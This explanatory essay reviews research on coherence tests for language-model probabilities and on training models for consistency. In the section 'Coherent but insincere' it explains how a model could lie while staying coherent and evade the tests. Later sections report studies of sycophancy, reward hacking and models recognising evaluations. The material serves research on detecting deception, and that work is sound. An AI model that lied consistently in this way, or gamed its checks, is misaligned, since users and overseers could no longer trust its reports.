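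A harder result concerns sets of the same size, reported by independent sources that are all equally reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, ask whether the more coherent set is then always more likely to be true. They write a₀ for the initial probability that all the claims are true, a₁ for the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. If x is the probability that a source asserts a claim when it is false, divided by the probability that it does so when the claim is true, then after all the reports

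P(all true) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …)

Good sources have a low x. The table applies the formula to their two example pairs of claims.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | P(both true), good sources (x = 0.1) | P(both true), poor sources (x = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Second pair | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The claims in the second pair tend to be true together or false together. Two good sources are unlikely both to be wrong, so their reports make the second pair more probable than the first. Reports from poor sources are too weak to overcome the second pair's low initial probability. If a measure based only on the initial probabilities ranks the first pair as more coherent, then the more coherent pair is less likely to be true when the sources are good. If it ranks the second pair higher, the more coherent pair is less likely to be true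 when the sources are poor.

The first pair had a higher initial probability, so a coherentist could ask to compare only sets that were equally probable at the start. Bovens and Hartmann show that, under this restriction, the more coherent set is more likely to be true for pairs, but not always for sets of three. They suspect that the mistake is to assume that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. Olsson proved a similar impossibility result by another method, starting from two witnesses who make the same report. Both results show that no score of this kind can guarantee that the higher-scoring set is more likely to be true, even when the sources are independent, which a model's answers are not. Neither result rules out that coherence is sometimes evidence of truth.

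### Coherent but empty

A set of answers can also be coherent even if it contains almost no information. A complete test on the stock-return events catches a forecaster that says 50% to everything, but not one that gives each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 and adds these up for the other events. The second forecaster's arbitrage profit is exactly zero, even if it never looks at the stock's past returns.

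This forecaster uses no information about stocks, but it would come first in a ranking by coherence. Its Brier score is 0.214 whatever the return turns out to be, which is slightly better than the 0.216 scored by the least accurate of the 15 models.

Certainty can be just as uninformative. To see whether it lay behind the near-zero arbitrage profit of the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Dragonevskiy measured how confident the model's answers were, using the index

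confidence = 1 − H(p)/H(0.5)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the answer. The index is 0 for a probability of 0.5 and 1 for a probability of 0 or 1. A probability of 0.95 scores about 0.7.

The 7B model scored close to 1 on the confidence index almost everywhere. Even its tenth percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question. Yet some of the questions were about fictional objects, for which the honest answer was often about 0.5. The 1.5B Qwen model was less coherent, but its confidence was moderate, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent gain in coherence with model size was "confident degeneration".

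SmolLM3-3B, from a different family, behaved more sensibly. Its confidence was 0.34 to 0.48 higher on questions about the real world, where it could have learned relevant facts, than on questions about fictional objects. This comparison doesn't require an answer key either, and a tester could report it alongside the arbitrage profit to identify models that are certain about everything. It would miss a model that was certain only about real things and wrong about them.

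### Coherent but insincere

All these tests score a model's answers. If some of those answers don't match what the model believes, a coherent set may describe beliefs it doesn't have.

Some lies do produce incoherence. Suppose a model has credence 0.8 in p, 0.7 in q and 0.6 in "p and q", and lies by subtracting each credence from 1, so that it reports 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. It would pass a negation test, because it would report 0.8 for not-p, which sums to 1 with its 0.2 for p. But its reports make "p and q" more probable than either p or q.

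A better liar would choose what it wants the user to believe and answer as an honest person with those beliefs would. If a model has credence 0.7 that a supplier will go bankrupt, it could report 0.1 for bankruptcy and 0.9 for survival, and give suitably low probabilities for unpaid debts and factory closures. No coherence test of these answers could reveal the lie, since someone who thinks the supplier will probably survive could honestly give the same answers.

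Coherence tests can make such a lie harder to maintain. The model has to make every related answer fit the lie, and it has to do so consistently across separate sessions without access to its earlier answers. Detectives question suspects separately for a similar reason, but suspects might forget the details they agreed on. A model doesn't need to remember its earlier answers if its weights reliably produce the same false story.

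Tests for lying therefore need other evidence of what the model believes. Smolin and Wilder point out that MASK, a benchmark for lying, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them. This comparison can catch a model that lies under pressure but answers honestly when asked neutrally. A model that gave the same false answer in both settings would pass.

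### Using consistency to find truth inside a network

If a model's statements might be insincere, researchers can look for its beliefs in its activations. They could train a probe on sentences that people have labelled true or false, but this is difficult for questions that people cannot answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues proposed using consistency in place of labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

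1. For each question, the researchers write one statement that answers yes and another that answers no.
2. They run both statements through the model and record its activations.
3. They remove the average difference between the two groups of activations, which mostly reflects the words "yes" and "no".
4. They train a probe that turns the activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the yes statement and the no statement are true.

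The training minimises

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term is the negation rule. The second is there because a probe could satisfy the first by giving 0.5 to everything. It pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth obeys such consistency rules and that few other features in a model are likely to. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy these rules equally well. For example, a probe could give 1 to the yes statement and 0 to the no statement when a question mentions an animal, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question, although the probe has nothing to do with truth.

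A simple probe can find a feature only if the activations encode it in a simple way, so the method will not necessarily find an arbitrary feature, such as one to do with animals. But the loss does not favor truth over the other features the probe can find. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that such probes tended to pick up whichever feature was most prominent. If every prompt included someone's opinion, for instance, the probe might learn to detect that opinion.

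*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair the method. It notes that removing the difference between "yes" and "no" takes away only the most prominent unwanted feature, and that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge either. It groups similar activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, to remove more of the unwanted features before the probe is trained.

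Another option is to demand more coherence, which would rule out the animal feature. "Eagles are birds and Paris is in France" mentions an animal, so the probe would label it true even though it labels "Paris is in France" false. A labelling that passes every logical test is still open to the alternative systems objection, since it might describe the world of a novel. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein, who found contrast-consistent search fragile in their own tests, also ask for evidence that the model uses the labelling.

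### When stated probabilities do not guide choices

A model may report coherent probabilities but make little use of them when it decides what to do, so its decisions are another source of evidence. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, gives conditions under which a model's reported probabilities cannot be the true beliefs of any rational agent, and applies them to medical diagnosis.

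*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, reports results for this kind of test on four diagnosis tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In one test, the researchers predicted which patients had the condition, first from the model's stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the patient, adding the decision should not have improved the predictions.

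The statistical test detected extra information in the decisions for all 16 combinations of model and task, but often not much. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The average reduction across models was 16.3% for heart disease and 2.1% for fever.

A second test checked whether the models became more likely to diagnose the condition as their stated probabilities rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout's choices on fever clearly violated this requirement. The stated probabilities were therefore usually somewhat related to the decisions, even when they left something out.

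Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability and found that the models whose choices best matched their stated probabilities were not always the most coherent. Passing all these tests would not prove that a model is sincere, since a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and choose its actions to match.

A model can also have good probabilities and use them badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between losses caused by beliefs that differ from an ideal Bayesian's and losses caused by failing to choose the best action for the stated payoffs. Suppose a treatment is worth giving when the chance of a disease exceeds 20%, and the evidence supports 30%. If one model estimates 10%, another estimates 30%, and both withhold the treatment, only the first has a mistaken belief. The second chooses the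 wrong action given its belief. A coherence test of the probabilities could miss both failures.

Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging for the best models. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all of a model's other answers together. They also framed the same decision as a probability threshold, as penalties for two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was framed as a bet. This could be caution about risk, so it is not necessarily irrational, but it means a stated probability alone would not predict what those models do.

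It also matters when the tester asks for a probability. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) followed models' reasoning through 1,004 decisions among four possible moves. The preferred move changed six times on average before the model committed to one, and a substantial part of the reasoning came after that. The models' reported beliefs also became slightly more certain around the point of commitment, with their average entropy falling from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. Further reasoning could have caused this change, or the models could have adjusted their beliefs to fit a choice they had already made. A tester who asks for a probability only at the end cannot tell which happened, and in the second case the stated belief would fit the action without having guided it.

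## Training models to pass coherence tests

Because a coherence test needs no answer key, developers could also use the test to train a model to contradict itself less. Ordinary training does this only indirectly, because pre-training raises the probability of each piece of text in its own context and reinforcement learning rewards each answer separately. A model that answered every question correctly would be consistent, since true answers never conflict. But when a model makes mistakes, its training score does not depend on whether those mistakes are consistent with each other.

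Suppose two models answer yes or no to 100 claims and their 100 negations, and each gets 20 of the 200 questions wrong. One model gets ten claims and their negations wrong, so it never contradicts itself. The other gets one answer wrong in each of 20 pairs, so it contradicts itself 20 times. A reward of one point per correct answer gives both models 180 points.

Training on correct answers can increase incoherence. When Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on facts alone, its accuracy on new facts rose from 55% to 86%. The median profit from betting on a claim and its negation also rose, from 0.237 to 0.331 per unit staked.

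### Scoring related answers together

Pres and colleagues propose adding a term that scores related answers together. For questions x₁ and x₂ with answers y₁ and y₂, a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) might equal 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. The same idea works for larger groups of answers. In its penalty form, training maximizes

L + λ × (average of φ)

where L is an ordinary training objective and λ sets how much consistency counts. Kim and colleagues' training against drift is one example of a relational objective.

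If L is the share of correct answers in the example, L is 0.9 for both models. With λ = 0.5, the consistent model's score stays at 0.9, while the other model's score falls by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to 0.8.

Pres and colleagues keep L in the formula because, with φ alone, a model could get a perfect score by declining to answer anything or by giving the false answer to every question.

If λ is above 0.5, the model can raise its total score by becoming consistently wrong. Each contradictory pair in the example contains one right answer and one wrong one. Correcting the wrong answer adds 1/200 to L and λ/100 through φ. Changing the right answer to a wrong one also removes the contradiction, so it adds the same λ/100 but lowers L by 1/200. L does not apply to questions whose answers nobody knows, so the two changes receive the same reward.

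The main argument for the proposal is that developers can often specify how answers should be related without knowing the answers. More data might eventually make models consistent, but Pres and colleagues think developers are close to using up the text they can easily obtain. Pres and colleagues also hope that training a model on some relations will teach it to satisfy others, much as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow new ones.

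Critics could object that this only moves the difficulty from finding the right answers to choosing the right relations. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing consistent answers, so language models can do the judging. Their reply is convincing for a claim and its negation, where logic fixes the relation, but less so for answers to users with different opinions, because a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. Language models also make mistakes when they judge large sets of claims, as the experiments on finding conflicts showed.

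A model trained for consistency may also become rigid where it should respond to context. Pres and colleagues accept that this is an open question, but think some loss of accuracy could be worthwhile if it made models easier to audit. They also acknowledge that researchers have often built structure into neural networks, and that larger, more general networks then did better. They argue that their proposal avoids this problem because it constrains the model's outputs without changing its architecture.

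They also take a safety objection seriously. Strong pressure for consistency might lead a model to represent itself as a single agent with stable traits, which could help it recognise evaluations and behave strategically. They reply that deception is harder to sustain when the constraints cover many situations and link a model's descriptions of itself to its behaviour. The link to behaviour is essential because a penalty that only compared a lying model's statements with each other would train it to lie consistently.

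### Self-training on an artificial language

Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), improved coherence without an explicit penalty. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial language whose sentences only state which of two items comes first. For each set of training texts, 15 simulated authors wrote about the order of up to 200 items. Each author was consistent, but they disagreed with each other. Betz and Richardson measured a model's credences by masking the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and looking at the probability the model gave to each.

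After this training, some models failed more than 15% of the transitivity checks. A model failed a check if its credence that A comes before C was lower than the product of its credences that A comes before B and that B comes before C. This is stricter than the laws of probability. If the two multiplied credences are both 0.7, the credence that A comes before C must be at least 0.49 to pass the check, but only 0.4 to be coherent.

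The models then trained on their own texts for 300 steps. At each step:

1. The program used sentences that the model strongly believed as prompts, and the model continued them.
2. The program kept the texts that the model itself rated as most probable.
3. The model trained on filling in masked words in those texts, mixed with some sentences from the original authors.

This procedure does not explicitly use any law of probability, but transitivity failures became less common. The models also came closer to satisfying the multiplication rule, cr(p given q) × cr(q) = cr(q given p) × cr(p), and their credences depended less on the order of the premises.

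The models' scores on other checks did not improve. Their credence in a conclusion, given premises that entail it, was often well below 1, mainly when they had strongly disbelieved the conclusion beforehand. They also did badly when asked for their credence in a sentence given that same sentence, perhaps because their training texts almost never repeated a sentence. They passed the negation check from the start, but the readout nearly guaranteed this because "before" and "after" are alternatives for the same blank, so their probabilities sum to about 1 in any model that has learned the grammar.

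Self-training also mattered when Betz and Richardson taught a model a claim that contradicted every author in its training data. When self-training continued, the model accepted the claim and adjusted related beliefs with little loss of coherence, but its credences became much less coherent when it trained only on the claim.

Betz and Richardson measured how well the model's credences fitted together, and left the accuracy of those credences to future work. A model that trains on the consequences of its strongest beliefs could become more coherent by spreading a mistake to its other beliefs. It is also unclear how far the results apply to English, because the experiment used a language with only one kind of sentence.

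### Adjusting forecasts to fit each other

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues left the model unchanged and adjusted its forecasts afterwards. Given a question, their program generated related questions and obtained probabilities for all of them from GPT-4o-mini. It treated these probabilities as market prices and calculated how a trader would move them to make the largest guaranteed profit. It then reported the new price of the original question as the adjusted forecast.

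The program adjusts a forecast by averaging it, in log-odds, with the forecast for a paraphrase of the same question. Suppose the model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. To answer the original question, the program combines 0.5 and 0.6 and reports about 0.55. To answer the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 and 0.7 and reports about 0.65. The two forecasts are still 0.10 apart because the program averaged each one with the forecast for a different paraphrase.

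Negation inconsistencies are easier to repair because negating a sentence twice usually gives back something close to the original, so the program combines nearly the same two forecasts whichever question it starts from. The gains were largest for negation, followed by paraphrase. Repeating the adjustment made the forecasts still more consistent, but using all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and Paleka and colleagues estimated that four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question. They therefore tested only the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks.

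The adjusted forecasts did not reliably do better on checks that the program had not used. The lack of a reliable gain in accuracy, mentioned earlier, is consistent with the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences always improves the Brier score, because the theorem concerns the total score for all the credences and the program reports only one of them. Suppose a model has credence 0.8 in p and 0.4 in not-p, and the nearest coherent credences are 0.7 and 0.3. If p is true, the total score improves from 0.20 to 0.18, but the score for p alone worsens from 0.04 to 0.09.

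Dragonevskiy had similarly mixed results from moving an untrained Qwen model's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of claims and negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where the adjustment forced the credences in two versions of the same claim to agree.

### Penalizing guaranteed profit

Dragonevskiy also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model against a bettor. The penalty is the profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's credences in a claim and its negation, |cr(p) + cr(not-p) − 1|/2, plus the profit from its credences in the same claim in two question formats, |cr₁(p) − cr₂(p)|/2. The second term adds the comparison between contexts that was missing in the example of the two authors.

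The first experiment combined this penalty with training on facts. The second added a term for accuracy:

loss = loss on facts + 0.3 × profit + 0.5 × (cr(p) − t)²

Here t is 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. The last term is a Brier score for the claims in the bets. Dragonevskiy left this term out for claims about fictional objects.

| Training | Runs | Profit on negations (median) | Profit across formats (mean) | Facts correct | Ordering questions correct |
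|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.099 | 55.3% | 72.0% |
| First experiment, facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| First experiment, with penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 78.9% | 70.4% |
| Second experiment, facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83.2% | 94.0% |
| Second experiment, with penalty and Brier term | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 84.8% | 91.4% |

In the first experiment, the penalty cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold, but two of the four runs collapsed. Their accuracy on ordering questions, which require combining several comparisons, fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, neither of which gives the bettor any profit. In one, every credence moved to 0.5. In the other, the credences were extreme and consistent with each other but no longer tracked the facts.

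The Brier term penalizes both kinds of collapse, and 8 of the 10 runs in the second experiment met Dragonevskiy's standard for stability. One of the other two narrowly missed it. The term may not fully explain this result, because Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps in that experiment and kept the version that did best on a combined measure of accuracy and coherence. This selection could have screened out some collapsed versions.

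Training with the Brier term but without the betting penalty lowered the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.0015. The Brier term alone did not reduce the profit across formats, so the agreement between formats came from the penalty. The penalty did not clearly improve accuracy, since the difference of 1.6 percentage points on facts is within the variation between runs.

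The method was less reliable on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The profit on negations fell from 0.118 to almost zero, but one of four runs collapsed, with only 51.3% of facts correct, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Four further runs, with either half the weight on the profit or more weight on the Brier term, did not collapse, but four runs are too few to establish that these changes solve the problem.

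### When consistency training makes sycophancy worse

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can also amplify sycophancy. Africa and Mani (2026) demonstrated this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on conversations in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The models then also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18, whose greatest common divisor is 6.

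The researchers then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These reward agreement between a model's outputs, or between its internal states, but do not score whether its credences obey the laws of probability. One method takes the model's answer to a plain question and trains it to give the same answer when the user adds an opinion. This should reduce sycophancy if the plain answer is good, but these models' plain answers often already contained the bad behaviour. The method raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 percentage points on average, and a version that matches internal activations raised it by 18.8. Across all seven methods, only 25% of 174 runs reduced sycophancy.

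The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by an average of 48.5 and 55.2 percentage points. Africa and Mani suggest that agreeing with the user is one stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms, so pressure for agreement strengthens the habit but disrupts reward hacking.

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions, so the risk may be smaller for ordinary chatbots. Training on answers chosen by a separate reward model also amplified sycophancy, so consistency is not the only possible cause.

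A model that confirms whatever answer a user proposes can be perfectly consistent across rewordings of that user's message, so a penalty for disagreement between rewordings would miss this fault. The model becomes inconsistent only when users propose different answers to the same problem, such as 6 and 8, so the penalty would need to compare its responses to those users.

### Why a check used in training is a weaker test

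Training a model on a coherence check may give users answers that pass it, which is useful in itself, but the check then provides weaker evidence about other properties, such as accuracy. Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs had almost no exploitable incoherence on negations, so a tester who looked only at that score would have preferred them to the far more accurate models trained on facts alone. Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to satisfy the consistency measure without forecasting any better.

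One safeguard is to keep some types of check out of training. Dragonevskiy trained on negations and agreement between formats, then tested chains of comparisons and conjunctions. The benefit carried over to chains of comparisons but not clearly to conjunctions. In the second experiment, the average profit on chains of comparisons was 0.0015, compared with 0.020 after training on facts alone and 0.0036 before any training. In the first, the profit on conjunctions ended at 0.069, almost exactly where it started.

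Testers can also change the wording. Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and tested it with a Russian phrase for "it is false that" not used in training. The median profit was 0.0052, far below the 0.126 for the model trained on facts alone but well above the near-zero profit with the familiar phrase, so part of what the model learned was specific to that phrase. The test questions also came from the same templates as the training questions, and nobody has shown that the improvement extends to ordinary prose. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways during training and counting disagreements between the descriptions as violations.

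Questions chosen by an adversary would be harder to prepare for. Andrews suggests having a second model look for questions that the first is likely to answer incoherently, as do Paleka and colleagues. Dragonevskiy tried a limited version, in which a small network divided its stakes among four genuine bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on the genuine bets without being told which they were. The trained model became about as coherent as before, but its accuracy on ordering questions averaged only 73.5%. The adversary chose from prepared bets, so searching for conflicts in free text remains untested. Paleka and colleagues also suggest drawing checks at random during training, which would reduce the computation needed to cover many types.

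Accuracy terms have the best evidence, but they require known answers. A developer can apply them to established facts and hope the benefit extends to questions nobody can yet answer. Africa and Mani add that developers should test for misbehaviour again after consistency training, even if the model passed beforehand.

Developers could also train for accuracy and use coherence only for testing. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions and reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks. Because the training did not reward coherence directly, the improvement is better evidence that the model's forecasting changed than the same score would be after training on the checks. This approach needs questions with known outcomes, but the coherence tests can cover events that are still years away.
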